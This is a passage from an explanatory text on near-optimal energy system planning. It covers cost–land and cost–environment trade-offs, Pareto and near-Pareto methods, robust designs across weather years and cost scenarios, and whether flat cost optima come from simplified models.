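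The answer would still apply only to that slack. Lombardi and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with tighter and wider limits. Pickering and colleagues did this for a subset of their searches. They generated 120 designs at 5% slack and 120 at 15%, and found fewer options at 5% and more at 15%.

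## What can a small increase in cost buy?

For a few percent more than the lowest cost, planners can often find designs that use much less land, do less environmental damage or spread power stations more evenly. The first improvements usually cost the least. But some objectives are expensive from the start, and improving one can make another worse.

### Why the first improvements are cheap

Take the region with wind, solar and gas again, and suppose that generating 1 TWh a year requires 100 square kilometres for wind, 20 for solar and practically nothing for gas. The cheapest plan, all wind, uses 10,000 square kilometres. Replacing wind with solar saves 80 square kilometres for every extra million euros, while replacing solar with gas saves only 20. A planner who wants to save land as cheaply as possible therefore replaces all the wind before adding any gas:

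| Above the minimum cost | Plan with the least land | Land (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | All wind | 10,000 |
| 1% | Half wind, half solar | 6,000 |
| 2% | All solar | 2,000 |
| 3% | Half solar, half gas | 1,000 |
| 4% | All gas | 0 |

Increasing the cost by 2% reduces land use by 8,000 square kilometres, but the next 2% reduces it by only another 2,000. These plans form a Pareto front, because none of them could use less land without costing more.

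Diminishing returns like these hold in any linear program, for the same reason that capacity ranges never widen faster as the slack grows. The first savings are therefore cheaper than later ones, but they are cheap in absolute terms only if the optimum is flat. If solar power cost 70 euros per megawatt-hour instead of 51, saving the first 80 square kilometres would cost 20 million euros with solar, or 1.6 million with gas.

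*Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (Dubois, Dumas and colleagues, 2023) examines the trade-off between cost and invested energy in Belgium's energy system in 2035. Invested energy is the energy needed to build the system, run it and obtain its fuels. The cheapest design cost 52.8 billion euros a year and required 74 TWh of invested energy. Spending 2.5% more saved about 10 TWh. Reaching the lowest possible figure, 61 TWh, raised the cost by almost 8%. By these figures, the first 10 TWh saved cost roughly 130 million euros each, and the last three cost about 900 million each.

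Other objectives cost more. Finke and Bertsch (2022), in *Implementing a highly adaptable method for the multi-objective optimisation of energy systems*, modelled a household that could cut its energy purchases from the public grids by 70%, but with a 20% increase in its costs.

### The epsilon-constraint method

To trace a curve like Belgium's, an analyst can use the epsilon-constraint method, which optimizes one objective and caps the others:

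minimize f_j(x) subject to f_k(x) ≤ ε_k for every other objective k.

Here ε_k is a cap in the objective's own units, such as euros or tonnes. Dubois and colleagues instead used ε as the slack, minimizing the energy invested while keeping the system cost below (1 + ε)v*. They repeated this for six values of ε from 0.25% to 7.5%, and each run gave one point on the Pareto front.

MGA imposes the same cap on cost but looks for a range of different plans instead of the best plan for one named objective. At 1% slack in the example, the epsilon-constraint method returns the even split between wind and solar. MGA could also return the all-wind plan, or a plan with 75 TWh of wind and 25 TWh of gas. Both use more land than the even split but may be better in other ways. Bergup and colleagues point out that MGA's plans may differ in what gets built but not in the ways stakeholders care about.

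Picking the plan that uses the least land from a set of MGA results, instead of minimizing land use directly, gives only the best plan the search happened to find.

### Land in the American West

This limitation affects *Land Use Trade-offs in Decarbonization of Electricity Generation in the American West*, in which Patankar, Sarkela-Basset and colleagues (2022) generated 160 zero-carbon electricity portfolios for the western United States, each costing at most 10% more than the cheapest. They assigned each portfolio's wind and solar farms to specific sites and counted the "riskier" sites, meaning those likely to cause conflict. They classed a site as riskier if it was far from a large city, in a relatively populated area, or on land that people had hardly touched or had heavily altered.

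Wind and solar equipment directly occupied between 36% less and 46% more land on riskier sites than in the cheapest portfolio. Portfolios with more "clean firm" power stations, such as nuclear and geothermal plants, tended to need less of this land. Patankar and colleagues conclude that the region must develop at least 14,000 square kilometres of riskier sites to stay within 10% of the minimum cost.

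That figure is probably too high. Patankar and colleagues chose the sites in each portfolio by cost, without trying to avoid riskier ones, and assessed the land only afterwards. They acknowledge that land-use criteria should ideally be constraints in the model.

The cost of protecting land depends on which other technologies are available. *Siting Clean Energy and Minimizing Habitat Loss*, from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), estimates that stronger environmental protection would raise the cost of a net-zero transition in the western United States by 3% by 2050 if the region electrified transport and buildings quickly. The increase would be 10% if the region relied only on renewables.

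Nearly every western state could avoid most riskier development within its own borders, but only if its neighbours built more. In the portfolio that minimized riskier solar development in California, Arizona had 5,400 square kilometres of it, 116% more than in the cheapest portfolio. No single portfolio gives every state its best outcome, just as none of the 441 designs for Europe did well on all nine measures.

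There are similar trade-offs between different kinds of land. Patankar and colleagues found that minimizing long-distance transmission lines increased the use of forest land by 42%.

### Environmental impacts in Portugal

Carbon-neutral designs can also differ in the damage done by mining, manufacturing and construction. In *The optimal is not always the best* (2025), de Tomás-Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues assessed 260 carbon-neutral designs for Portugal's energy system in 2050, all within 10% of the minimum cost. They used life cycle assessment, which adds up impacts from raw materials onwards, to measure effects on climate, land, water, ecotoxicity and materials.

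Environmental impacts ranged from 50% lower than in the cheapest design to 350% higher. The cheapest design used more land than at least three-quarters of the alternatives and had about average climate impact, but it did better than roughly three-quarters of them on ecotoxicity and materials. Spending more could therefore produce a cleaner system, but many of the more expensive designs were worse than the cheapest one.

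Most of the variation came from the balance between wind, solar and batteries. Designs that relied more on batteries had a greater impact on materials, and those with more solar farm power used more water, mainly because making silicon for the panels requires a lot of it. Designs with a lot of onshore wind needed less of both and usually had lower impacts.

This produced an awkward result for anyone who values a diverse electricity supply, for example because it may be more resilient. De Tomás-Pascual and colleagues measured diversity with the Gini-Simpson index,

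D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where each p is one technology's share of electricity production. A system with a single technology scores 0, and one with four equal shares scores 0.75. More diverse designs had higher impacts on all five measures. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the most diverse designs always had the highest impacts, ranged from 0.39 for materials to 0.67 for ecotoxicity.

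The more diverse designs may have had higher impacts because of the technologies they added, rather than because of diversity itself. The least diverse designs got most of their electricity from wind, which had low impacts, so diversifying meant adding solar power, batteries and imports. A system that relied almost entirely on solar would also score low on diversity, but it would not have wind's low impacts. The correlations also depend on the search method, since 180 of the 260 runs were set up to push a technology towards its minimum or maximum.

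The ranking of technologies could change too. De Tomás-Pascual and colleagues updated the electricity supply used in manufacturing to 2050, but not the efficiency of solar panels and batteries or the materials needed to make them. They say they aimed to show what the combined method can do, not to calculate exact impacts.

### Spreading power generation more evenly

The cheapest renewable system for Europe concentrates generation where wind and sunshine are best. *Costs of Regional Equity and Autarky in a Renewable European Power System* (Neumann, 2020) calculated the cost of spreading generation more evenly. The model divided Europe into 200 regions and minimized the cost of a fully renewable power system, while requiring each country or region to generate at least a set share of the electricity it consumed each year.

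| Requirement | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Each country generates at least 80% of its yearly consumption | less than 2% |
| Each country generates 100% | less than 4% |
| Each region generates at least 50% | 5% |
| Each region generates 100% | 18% |
| Countries cannot trade electricity | more than 40% |
| Each region supplies itself at all times | 85% |

The cost again rises faster as the requirement becomes stricter. Moving the regions halfway to a yearly balance between generation and consumption adds 5% to the cost, and moving them the rest of the way adds another 13%. A yearly balance is far cheaper than self-sufficiency because regions can still trade electricity when the weather differs between them.

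Even a complete balance between countries leaves generation uneven within each one. Requiring every region to balance solves that problem but shifts investment from offshore wind to onshore wind and solar. Neumann notes that onshore wind often meets local opposition, so a more equal distribution might not be more popular.

Equal generation is only one idea of fairness. *A low-carbon electricity sector in Europe risks sustaining regional inequalities* (Sasse and Trutnevyte, 2023) looked at investment, jobs and pollution in 296 European regions. It found that cutting emissions in line with a 2050 net-zero goal would benefit the continent as a whole by 2035. But the benefits could be concentrated in wealthy parts of northern Europe, while regions in the south and southeast faced greater harm and had less capacity to adapt.

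### Looking beyond the Pareto front

A Pareto front leaves out very different plans that are almost as good. Near-Pareto methods look for those plans by relaxing several objectives at once. Finke, Kachirayil and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling to generate near-Pareto-optimal alternatives (MGPA)*, describe four steps:

1. Choose the objectives, and the variables in which the plans should differ.
2. Find the Pareto front.
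3. Decide how far a plan may fall short of the front.
4. Search within that limit for different plans.

Dubois and colleagues define the limit precisely. A plan x is near-Pareto-optimal if there is at least one plan x̂ on the front for which

f_k(x) ≤ (1 + ε_k) f_k(x̂) for every objective k.

Each objective has its own slack, ε_k. In the example, the front contains mixtures of wind and solar and mixtures of solar and gas, but none of wind and gas. Suppose a plan may cost up to 1% more than the even split between wind and solar, but may not use more land. A plan with half wind and half gas then qualifies, because it costs 5.1 billion euros instead of 5.05 billion and uses 5,000 square kilometres instead of 6,000. Planners in a region where people object to solar farms would want to know about this option.

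The definition allows plans that are far from the best use of their budget. The plan with wind and gas is one of these if only cost and land matter, because the all-solar plan also costs 5.1 billion euros and uses only 2,000 square kilometres.

In an earlier study of two German towns, Brühl and Meckenheim, Finke, Kachirayil and colleagues (2023) found that heating technologies changed only gradually along the Pareto front between cost and emissions. These preliminary results appear in *Combining Pareto front-generating and diversifying optimisation methods for municipal energy systems planning*. The front was useful for choosing an emissions target, since it showed that at a cost of 200 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, Brühl could cut emissions by about 35% and Meckenheim by about 65%. But once a town had chosen its target, nearby points on the front offered little choice of technology.

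In Belgium, the cheapest design used 185 TWh of domestic energy a year, and the design with the least invested energy used 164 TWh. When Dubois and colleagues allowed both cost and invested energy to be 1% above their values at some point on the Pareto front, domestic energy could fall to 130 TWh. The true minimum may be lower, because they searched around only a limited number of points on the front.

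Imports were much harder to reduce. They could fall from 202 TWh in the cheapest design to 180 TWh at 1% slack, but no amount of slack brought them below 174 TWh. But at 5% slack in both objectives, the system could do almost entirely without any one import, whether renewable methanol, gas or electricity.

Adding objectives can also create more must-haves. Schricker, Luka and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil the Subconscious Optimum*, studied an industrial site with three objectives: yearly cost, upfront investment and the amount of energy bought from outside. They chose one compromise plan on the Pareto front and found 5,576 designs close to it on all three. Every design had at least 15 megawatts of wind power, because wind was needed to keep electricity purchases low. The same cap on cost alone would have allowed all these designs and possibly others with less wind.

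### Who pays for the improvement

A small percentage of a national energy budget is a large amount of money. North American Clean Energy's *Net-Zero by 2050 while Minimizing Land-Use Impacts* puts expected US spending on the clean energy transition at 1.87 trillion dollars. Building with less impact on land and communities would add about 6.3%, or roughly 118 billion dollars. Fewer cancelled projects and faster permits might offset some of that increase.

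The people who pay may not be the people who benefit. Someone living near a proposed wind farm gains if the developer builds elsewhere, while electricity customers across the country may share the cost. System cost is the sum of everyone's costs, so a 2% increase could mean slightly higher bills for all customers or much higher bills for a few.

Companies in a competitive market have no reason to choose a near-optimal plan on their own, because it costs more than the cheapest one. *Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition* (Finke, Esser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a government could get them to choose it by using suitable penalties or subsidies to make it the cheapest.

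In the example, a yearly charge of 12,500 euros per square kilometre would make wind and solar equally expensive. With a slightly higher charge, companies would build only solar farms. This would raise the system cost by 100 million euros a year, and the companies would also pay the government about 25 million euros in land charges. The system cost leaves out that payment because it only moves money from the companies to the government, but the companies may still pass it on to their customers.

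## Does the freedom of choice survive bad weather years and wrong cost assumptions?

Much of the freedom survives, but the harshest weather and the least favourable assumptions determine how much. A near-optimal design is certain to work only for the inputs used to calculate it. Kebrich, Engelhardt and colleagues (2025) tested this limitation for Germany in *Robust Capacity Expansion Modelling for Renewable Energy Systems*. They calculated the cheapest fully renewable power system without imports for each of the 40 weather years from 1980 to 2019, then tested each design against the weather of the other years.

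All 40 designs ran short of electricity in several other years, and some shortfalls reached about half of demand. The designs also varied widely. Some had no offshore wind, but it made up over 13% of the cost of the design for 2014. The test may be too harsh because Kebrich and colleagues used electricity demand from 2012 for every year, so some of the worst shortages combine a cold spell from 2012 with a windless spell from another year.

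### The overlap between near-optimal spaces

Analysts map a near-optimal space for each scenario (a set of weather and cost assumptions). They then take the intersection of these spaces to find the designs that work in every scenario.

Take the region with only wind and solar, at 50 and 51 euros per megawatt-hour, and suppose that turbines generate 20% less in a calm year. Let w and s now measure capacity by its output in a normal year, in TWh, and let the region waste any surplus. The yearly cost is 50w + 51s million euros whatever the weather, but the requirements differ:

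- normal year: w + s ≥ 100
- calm year: 0.8w + s ≥ 100.

The cheapest plan for the normal year is all wind, at 5 billion euros, and it leaves the region 20 TWh short in a calm year. The cheapest plan for the calm year is all solar, at 5.1 billion. At 1% slack, no plan is near-optimal in both years, because the normal year's budget is 5.05 billion euros and every plan that works in the calm year costs at least 5.1 billion. At 2% slack, only the all-solar plan is near-optimal in both.

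Here each year's budget depends on its own minimum cost. Analysts can instead use a common budget, which applies the slack to the most expensive scenario:

budget = (1 + ε) × the highest minimum cost in any scenario.

At 2% slack, the common budget is 5.202 billion euros, and the intersection includes plans with up to 11 TWh of wind. But that budget is 4% above the minimum cost for the normal year.

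When each scenario has its own budget, the smallest slack that keeps at least one plan within budget in every scenario equals the lowest worst-case regret. It was 2.2% for the German factory site that Schricker and colleagues studied. Plans optimized for a single scenario had regrets of up to 30.9% in the others.

### Forty-one years of European weather

*Intersecting near-optimal spaces* (Grochowicz, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to Europe's power system with weather from 1980 to 2020. The model represented most countries by one location each and used three-hour time steps. It kept existing nuclear plants, hydropower and transmission lines, and required a 95% cut in emissions from 1990 levels.

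The cheapest system cost 121 billion euros a year with the weather of 2020 and 152 billion with that of 1985. Onshore wind capacity differed by up to 243 GW between the designs for single weather years. Grochowicz and colleagues set a common budget of about 160 billion euros, which is 5% above the minimum cost for 1985 and 32% above the minimum for 2020.

The five dimensions of each year's space are yearly investment in solar, onshore wind, offshore wind, gas turbines and new transmission. For each year, 160 model runs found points on the edge of the space, and the convex hull of those points approximates the space. Each flat face of a hull corresponds to a linear inequality, so the intersection of the hulls contains the combinations of investment that satisfy the inequalities for all 41 years.

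The intersection contained designs even at a slack of 2.5%. At 5%, it had 79% of the volume of the near-optimal space for 1985 and 36% for 1987, but only 1% to 10% for any other year. Most of the restrictions therefore came from two hard years, 1985 and 1987. A planner who used only an ordinary year would find many options that fail or exceed the budget in other weather.

The loss of choice is smaller than these volumes suggest. If a five-dimensional space shrinks to 10% of its volume without changing shape, it is still 63% as wide in every direction. At 1% of its volume, it is 40% as wide.

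The cheapest European designs for 1985 and 1987 also ran through all 41 years with negligible shortages, which none of the German designs did. The European system could use some gas and trade electricity between countries, while the German one had to rely on its own renewables and storage.

### Choosing a design in the middle

An intersection still leaves a planner with many designs to choose from. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* lists as a weakness of near-optimal spaces that they provide no measure of how good each solution is. Grochowicz and colleagues chose the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the intersection. If its faces are the inequalities aⱼ·y ≤ bⱼ, a small linear program finds the centre y and the radius r:

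maximize r subject to aⱼ·y + r‖aⱼ‖ ≤ bⱼ for every face j.

The cheapest design that works in every year lies on the edge of the intersection, so a small change, such as a cut in spending on wind farms, can make it fail. The five totals of the design at the centre could move by up to 3.4 billion euros a year in any direction, and the design would still work in every weather year.

This extra room made the central design about 7% more expensive than the design found by optimizing a single model over all 41 weather years at once. The central design cost about 146 billion euros a year, averaged over all the weather years, compared with 137 billion for the other design.

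The central design had more onshore wind and solar power and less offshore wind than that joint optimum. It also had more gas turbines than most single-year designs, but ran them less because it had more renewable power. Its carbon dioxide emissions were 48% of the limit, while the joint optimum's emissions reached the limit.

Some of these features come from the method. The ball extends equally far in all directions, so its centre must include at least 3.4 billion euros a year of every technology the analyst tracks, whether or not it is needed. In the region with wind and solar, the all-solar plan works in both years, but the centre at 2% slack still includes 0.7 TWh of wind. The lower emissions are not unique to the centre, since the cheapest design for 1985 had enough renewable capacity for a hard year and therefore also stayed below the emission limit when it ran through all 41 years.

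The preference for onshore over offshore wind also depended on the emission target. When Grochowicz and colleagues required a 100% emission cut, offshore wind became more valuable, and robust designs needed hydrogen storage and more transmission.

### Turning totals into an actual system

A point in the intersection specifies only five totals and leaves open where to build. The same amount of wind power might work in one year only if most turbines are in Spain, and in another only if most are in Poland. The total would then be feasible in each year, but no single system with that total would work in both.

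Grochowicz and colleagues therefore fixed the central totals and solved a model covering all 41 years to find the locations. This took 35 hours and 134 gigabytes of memory, and the method was meant to avoid calculations of this kind. They also tried two shortcuts based on single-year runs. For comparison, they took the cheapest design for 1985 and enlarged everything in it by the same factor until it required the same investment. All four designs had the same operating budget.

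| Design | Demand unmet or met over budget, 1980–2020 |
|---|---|
| Central totals, locations chosen using all 41 years | 0% |
| Central totals, locations chosen using 1985 | 0.032% |
| Central totals, average of 41 single-year choices | 0.081% |
| Cheapest design for 1985, enlarged | 0.090% |

The shortcuts worked well, but so did enlarging the design for a hard year. The central design was therefore only slightly more reliable. The map is useful mainly because it offers a range of alternatives, which an enlarged optimum does not.

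### Weather, costs and land together

Van Greevenbroek and colleagues extended the method to a European energy system with net-zero emissions, including heating, transport and industry. They combined three difficult weather years (1985, 1987 and 2010) with four sets of assumptions:

- standard costs and land limits
- solar power 39% more expensive
- wind power 24% more expensive
- a third as much land for solar farms.

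This gave 12 scenarios. They set the common budget 5% above the minimum cost of the most expensive one, and mapped the spaces separately for seven regions, with 450 model runs per region and scenario. Across Europe, the intersections still allowed wide ranges:

| Yearly investment | Least (billion euros) | Most (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 59 | 180 |
| Onshore wind | 58 | 316 |
| Offshore wind | 0.1 | 159 |
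| All wind | 166 | 329 |
| Hydrogen infrastructure | 34 | 119 |
| All wind and solar | 338 | 461 |

Individual regions had even more freedom relative to their size. Any one region could do without hydrogen infrastructure, and most could do without onshore wind or without solar power. The main exceptions were the region around the Adriatic, which needed solar power, and Germany and the British Isles, which needed wind power. Britain and Ireland needed at least 12.3 billion euros a year of wind investment, or about 100 GW, which is three times today's capacity. These minimums are partly due to the model requiring every country to produce at least 75% of the energy it uses over a year.

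One region's choices could also widen or narrow the options elsewhere. If Germany built little wind and solar power, the rest of Europe had few workable designs left. Investing another 35 billion euros a year in German wind and solar greatly widened the range of options in the rest of Europe, although it left less money to spend outside Germany.

The results depend heavily on the strictest scenarios. When van Greevenbroek and colleagues left out the three scenarios with little land for solar farms, the minimum investment in wind across Europe fell from 166 billion euros a year to 26 billion.

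Removing a restriction can leave fewer options. Dropping the 75% rule in the Germany-focused version of the model lowered the minimum cost and, with it, the budget, so the intersection shrank. A larger supply of biomass had the same effect.

The table is also hard to read as a list of things to build, because its totals are in euros and the same money buys less when prices rise. For example, 60 billion euros a year pays for about 1,200 GW of solar at standard prices but only about 870 GW at the higher price. A point in the intersection is therefore a way of dividing money that works in all 12 scenarios, but the number of panels and turbines it pays for can differ from one scenario to another.

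### Sweeping through technology costs

Three sets of costs are a small sample of possible futures. Neumann and Brown (2023), in *Broad ranges of investment configurations for renewable power systems*, varied five costs continuously in a model of a fully renewable European power system:

| Technology | Lowest cost (euros per kilowatt) | Highest cost (euros per kilowatt) |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 800 | 1,190 |
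| Offshore wind | 1,420 | 1,950 |
| Solar | 420 | 620 |
| Batteries | 316 | 1,306 |
| Hydrogen storage | 668 | 2,002 |

For each sampled combination of costs, Neumann and Brown found the cheapest design and then minimized and maximized the capacity of each technology at slacks of 1% to 8%. This took more than 50,000 model runs, which still could not cover every combination, so they fitted surrogate models, which are simple formulas that approximate the output of a slow model. Each formula was a polynomial that used the five costs to predict one result, such as the least possible solar capacity at 4% slack. To save time, they fitted the formulas to a mixture of runs from a coarse model with 37 regions and a detailed one with 128.

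The minimum cost ranged from 160 to 220 billion euros a year, but many choices remained available across most of the cost combinations:

| Option | Slack | How often it was possible |
|---|---|---|
| No batteries | 4% | about 90% of cases |
| No offshore wind | 4% | most cases |
| Any solar capacity from 100 to 1,000 GW | 8% | about 90% of cases |
| No hydrogen storage | 8% | about 25% of cases |
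| No onshore wind | 8% | few cases |

Building 900 GW of wind was very likely possible within 3% of the minimum cost, while systems with less than 600 GW were rarely near-optimal. If costs were allowed to rise 8% above the minimum, the grid could be from 30% larger than today's to three times today's size.

Some of these results differ from Neumann and Brown's earlier study, which used a single set of costs. That study found that a fully renewable European system could do without onshore wind at 4% slack but needed 7.5% to do without offshore wind. In the new study, offshore wind could be dropped at lower slack than onshore wind. One likely reason is that the earlier study assumed onshore wind cost 1,330 euros per kilowatt, which is above the new study's whole range. Both studies found that the system needed a large amount of wind power in total and some grid reinforcement. The requirements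 for groups of technologies therefore changed less with the new costs than the findings about which kind of wind was dispensable.

The percentages come from treating every cost within the ranges as equally likely and using a single weather year, 2013, so they are not probabilities that an option will turn out well. The cost of transmission was held constant, which may partly explain why the need for transmission seemed so stable.

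Neumann and Brown also measured the slack from each cost combination's own minimum and let the rest of the system adjust to those costs. A solar capacity that was possible in 90% of cases might therefore need different amounts of wind and storage in each case. A planner who must choose everything before learning the costs has less freedom than these ranges suggest.

### Putting the uncertainty inside the model

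Stochastic and robust optimization avoid that problem by requiring the same investments in every scenario while letting operation adapt. Let x be the investments, at cost c·x, and let Q(x, u) be the lowest cost of operating them in scenario u. If scenario u has probability pᵤ, the two approaches are

- stochastic optimization: minimize c·x + Σ pᵤQ(x, u)
- robust optimization: minimize c·x + the largest Q(x, u) in any scenario.

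The 137-billion-euro design for Europe comes from a stochastic optimization with 41 equally likely weather years. Kebrich and colleagues used a robust approach, in which they optimized a system for one year, tested it in the others, and added extra demand or harsher weather wherever the system ran short. Repeating this until almost no shortages remained raised the yearly cost by only 1.6% to 2.9%.

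Robust problems can be very hard to solve because the search for the worst scenario has to account for the best way to operate the system in each scenario. *Robust Design of Multi-Energy Systems Accounting for Mixed-Integer Operational Problems* (2026) notes that these later operating decisions create several levels of optimization. Both approaches also normally return only one design.

Analysts can map the near-optimal space of a stochastic model too, but this takes a lot of computing. Each run of the 41-year European model takes 35 hours, so 160 runs would take about 230 days one after another. Grochowicz and colleagues estimate that mapping the 41 years separately takes about 40 hours on a 64-core computer.

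Schricker and colleagues nevertheless prefer to put all the scenarios in one model and explore the intersection directly. Mapping each scenario separately can use many runs on designs that fail in other scenarios, and may miss designs at the edge of the intersection. In a joint model, every run returns one set of investments that meets the regret limit in all scenarios. They showed that this works for a factory site with seven scenarios, a much smaller problem than a continental power system with 41 weather years.

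### What the scenarios leave out

An intersection protects only against the scenarios that went into it. In the 12-scenario study, no scenario made both wind and solar power more expensive. Van Greevenbroek and colleagues call their selection of scenarios a starting point. All the scenarios also use the same model equations, so the intersection doesn't protect against any errors in those equations.

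Even four decades of weather can miss important extremes. Grochowicz, Bloomfield and Victoria (2025), in *Preparing for the worst*, modelled Europe's power system with 80 years of weather, from 1941 to 2021. Two of the hardest winters, 1941/42 and 1962/63, and the most severe short event, in January 1966, predate the 1980–2020 sample. The need for backup power from hydrogen ranged from almost nothing with 2019/20 weather to 77 GW with 1965/66 weather.

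These extremes matter most for systems with no emissions. When Grochowicz and colleagues required a 99% emissions cut instead of 100%, Europe's existing gas plants could supply all the backup power. The earlier 41-year study allowed even more emissions, so January 1966 might have changed its results less.

The start date of each modelled year also matters, because calendar years split every winter in two. The 41-year study used calendar years, while the 80-year study ran each year from July to June to keep winters whole. Both studies assumed that operators know the whole year's weather in advance and can fill their storage in time.

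None of the 80 years combined a very hard winter with a short event as severe as that of January 1966, but a future year could. Grochowicz and colleagues suggest that planners use a few carefully chosen hard years instead of decades of data, or build an artificial year that puts the January 1966 event into the winter of 1962/63.

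## Are flat cost optima real or a product of simplified models?

Flat optima are partly real, because several ways of supplying electricity cost nearly the same. But simplified models can make technologies look more interchangeable than they are. Measuring slack as a percentage of total cost can also make a range look wider even when the options have not changed.

### The penalty for leaving the optimum

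If a linear program has a single cheapest design, moving away from it in a given direction at first raises the cost by a fixed amount per unit. Call this amount the penalty, p. In the region with wind at 50 euros per megawatt-hour and solar at 51, each TWh of solar that replaces wind adds 1 million euros a year, so p is 1 million. The slack leaves εv* to spend on such changes, which gives

range ≈ εv* ÷ p.

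At 1% slack, this is 50 million divided by 1 million, or 50 TWh. Because the penalty in a linear program never falls as a design moves further from the optimum, the formula gives the widest possible range in that direction. The true range is narrower if the penalty rises or the design reaches another limit.

An optimum is flat if the penalty for moving away from it is small relative to the total cost. In Neumann and Brown's fully renewable European system, onshore wind capacity could change by about 200 GW if total cost was allowed to rise by 0.5%, or 1.2 billion euros a year. The average penalty was therefore about 6 euros a year per kilowatt changed, or 5% of the annual cost of a kilowatt of onshore wind.

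The cost of replacing solar power rose steeply as more of it was removed. Replacing the first third of the solar capacity cost at most 2.5 billion euros a year, or about 15 euros per megawatt-hour if output fell in proportion to capacity. Replacing the other two-thirds cost at least 47 euros per megawatt-hour.

### Why adding a fixed cost widens the range

If the model of the region also includes 5 billion euros a year for a grid that every plan needs, the minimum cost doubles to 10 billion euros and a 1% slack rises from 50 million to 100 million. The larger slack allows 100 TWh of solar instead of 50, enough to replace every turbine, even though solar still costs 1 euro more per megawatt-hour than wind and the region has no new options.

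The costs a modeller chooses to count also affect how much a design can change within a given slack. Neumann and Brown treated existing hydropower as already paid for. At their prices, counting river hydropower as a new investment would add about 125 million euros a year per gigawatt to the total cost, so the same percentage slack would leave more money for changes to wind and solar.

A whole energy system costs more than its power sector alone, so the same percentage slack allows more spending on changes to the cheapest design. In the European energy system that Millinger and colleagues studied, a 1% slack was about 8 billion euros a year, over three times the 2.5 billion in Neumann and Brown's power system. Studies would be easier to compare if they stated the slack in euros as well as percent.

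### More detail can only remove designs at a fixed budget

Viens and colleagues prove that any generation plan that works within a given budget in a more detailed model of a power grid also works within that budget in a simpler one. They consider three models of the same grid. The simplest requires only that total generation equal total demand. The second adds limits on the capacity of each line, and the third adds the physical laws that determine how power divides among the lines. The result holds because each model adds constraints to the previous one without changing the generation costs.

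The same reasoning applies whenever a simplification only leaves out constraints. At a fixed budget in euros, restoring the constraints can remove designs but never add any. If the budget is instead a fixed percentage above the minimum cost, restoring them can also add designs, because the minimum cost may rise. Suppose the region's grid can carry only 80 TWh of wind power. The cheapest plan then includes 20 TWh of solar and costs 5.02 billion euros. At 1% slack, solar can range from 20 to about 70 TWh, compared with 0 to 50 TWh without the grid limit, so the range shifts but doesn't narrow.

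Viens and colleagues also give an example in which a cheapest plan from the simpler models would fail in practice. In that plan, one generator supplies all the demand, but it could not do so alone once the power that lines lose as heat is included, which the models ignore. A plan that splits the output equally between two generators has the same modeled cost.

Some simplifications change costs or yields instead of leaving out constraints, so correcting them can move the near-optimal space in either direction.

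### Averaged hours

Using more time steps should narrow the space of feasible designs at a fixed budget. Any plan that balances supply and demand in every hour also balances them on average, but the reverse isn't true, because a plan may meet average demand and still fail at night.

In the original wind-and-solar example, every unit of solar can replace a unit of wind. Suppose instead that the region uses half its electricity at night, that wind blows evenly around the clock, and that storing electricity costs 20 euros per megawatt-hour. Half of each added unit of solar must then be stored. This raises the penalty from 1 million to 11 million euros per TWh, so a 1% slack allows 4.5 TWh of solar instead of 50.

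Time steps also have a large effect on the optimum in real models:

- *The Sensitivity of Power System Expansion Models* (2020) found that results for Europe were most sensitive to time steps close to the period over which storage operates. It recommends steps shorter than six hours when a model includes batteries.
- Moksnes and Usher (2023), in *Quantifying the relative importance of the spatial and temporal resolution*, studied electricity planning in Kenya and Benin. The number of time steps strongly influenced every result they assessed, and they recommend improving it before adding geographical detail.
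- *The Pareto-Optimal Temporal Aggregation of Energy System Models* (2021) found that averaging affects some technologies much more than others.

These studies looked at the cheapest design, which can be less stable than the near-optimal space. In the triangle example from Viens and colleagues, if the right side is exactly vertical, every point on it from (100, 1) to (100, 100) is optimal. Moving the top corner to (99, 100) leaves (100, 1) as the only optimum. But with 1% slack, y can take any value from 1 to 100 in both versions.

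Some evidence suggests that energy models behave similarly. According to a 2026 factory study by Schricker and colleagues, *Systematic temporal aggregation for rapid modeling to generate alternatives of energy systems* (Simarik, Delubac and colleagues, 2025) found that averaging time steps affects near-optimal designs less than it affects the cheapest design. Schricker and colleagues reduced each year to four typical days, and they still call for more tests of how this affects their own results.

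Flatness has also persisted as models have become more detailed. Of the nine earlier studies of near-optimal energy systems that Neumann and Brown list, one covered 2,258 locations but only one time step, and another covered all 8,760 hours of a year but only one location. Their own model combined 100 locations with 4,380 time steps, and they still found wide ranges at 0.5% slack. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different places and technologies, but it counts against the idea that flatness comes only from very coarse models.

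### Averaged places

A model that merges many places into one region ignores the transmission bottlenecks within it, so adding them back should narrow the space of near-optimal designs at a fixed budget. The model also replaces good and bad sites with an average one. Correcting this can widen the space close to the optimum and narrow it further away.

To see why, suppose solar still costs 51 euros per megawatt-hour, but wind costs 49 at the best site and rises steadily to 53 at the worst. The cheapest plan for the region is now half wind and half solar, because the next wind site would cost exactly as much as solar. Moving t TWh from one source to the other adds 0.02t² million euros. The first changes add almost no cost because they replace generation at one site with only slightly more expensive generation at another.

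At 0.1% slack, solar can now vary by 32 TWh, compared with only 5 TWh in the original example. But the penalty keeps growing with distance from the optimum, and beyond 25 TWh each further TWh costs more than it did originally. The cost curve is level at its lowest point when the cheapest plan is a mixture and costs change smoothly, so straight-line costs are not what makes an optimum flat.

Finer maps also add choices about where to build, as in the 97-location European model that Lombardi and colleagues used to test SPORES. These choices increase the number of designs but do not necessarily widen the range for a technology's total.

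The number of locations may matter less than the number of time steps for such totals. *The Sensitivity of Power System Expansion Models* found that a few dozen locations were reasonable for Europe as long as the weather data contained no fine local detail. But Moksnes and Usher found that in Kenya and Benin, geographical detail significantly affected how many distribution lines the model built to reach people without electricity.

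### Perfect foresight

Models are usually given the whole year's weather in advance, so storage can be filled just before a calm spell. Without this foresight, fewer designs should fit within a fixed budget. An operator with perfect foresight can do anything that an operator without it can, so imperfect forecasts never make a design cheaper. They would probably raise costs most for designs that depend heavily on storage.

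Assuming perfect foresight over decades has a similar effect. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies of long-term energy plans, warns that this assumption often leads models to overstate how well systems would cope with disruptions. Some models instead plan one period at a time, which can lock a system into investments that later prove unsuitable. These models often still assume perfect foresight of the weather.

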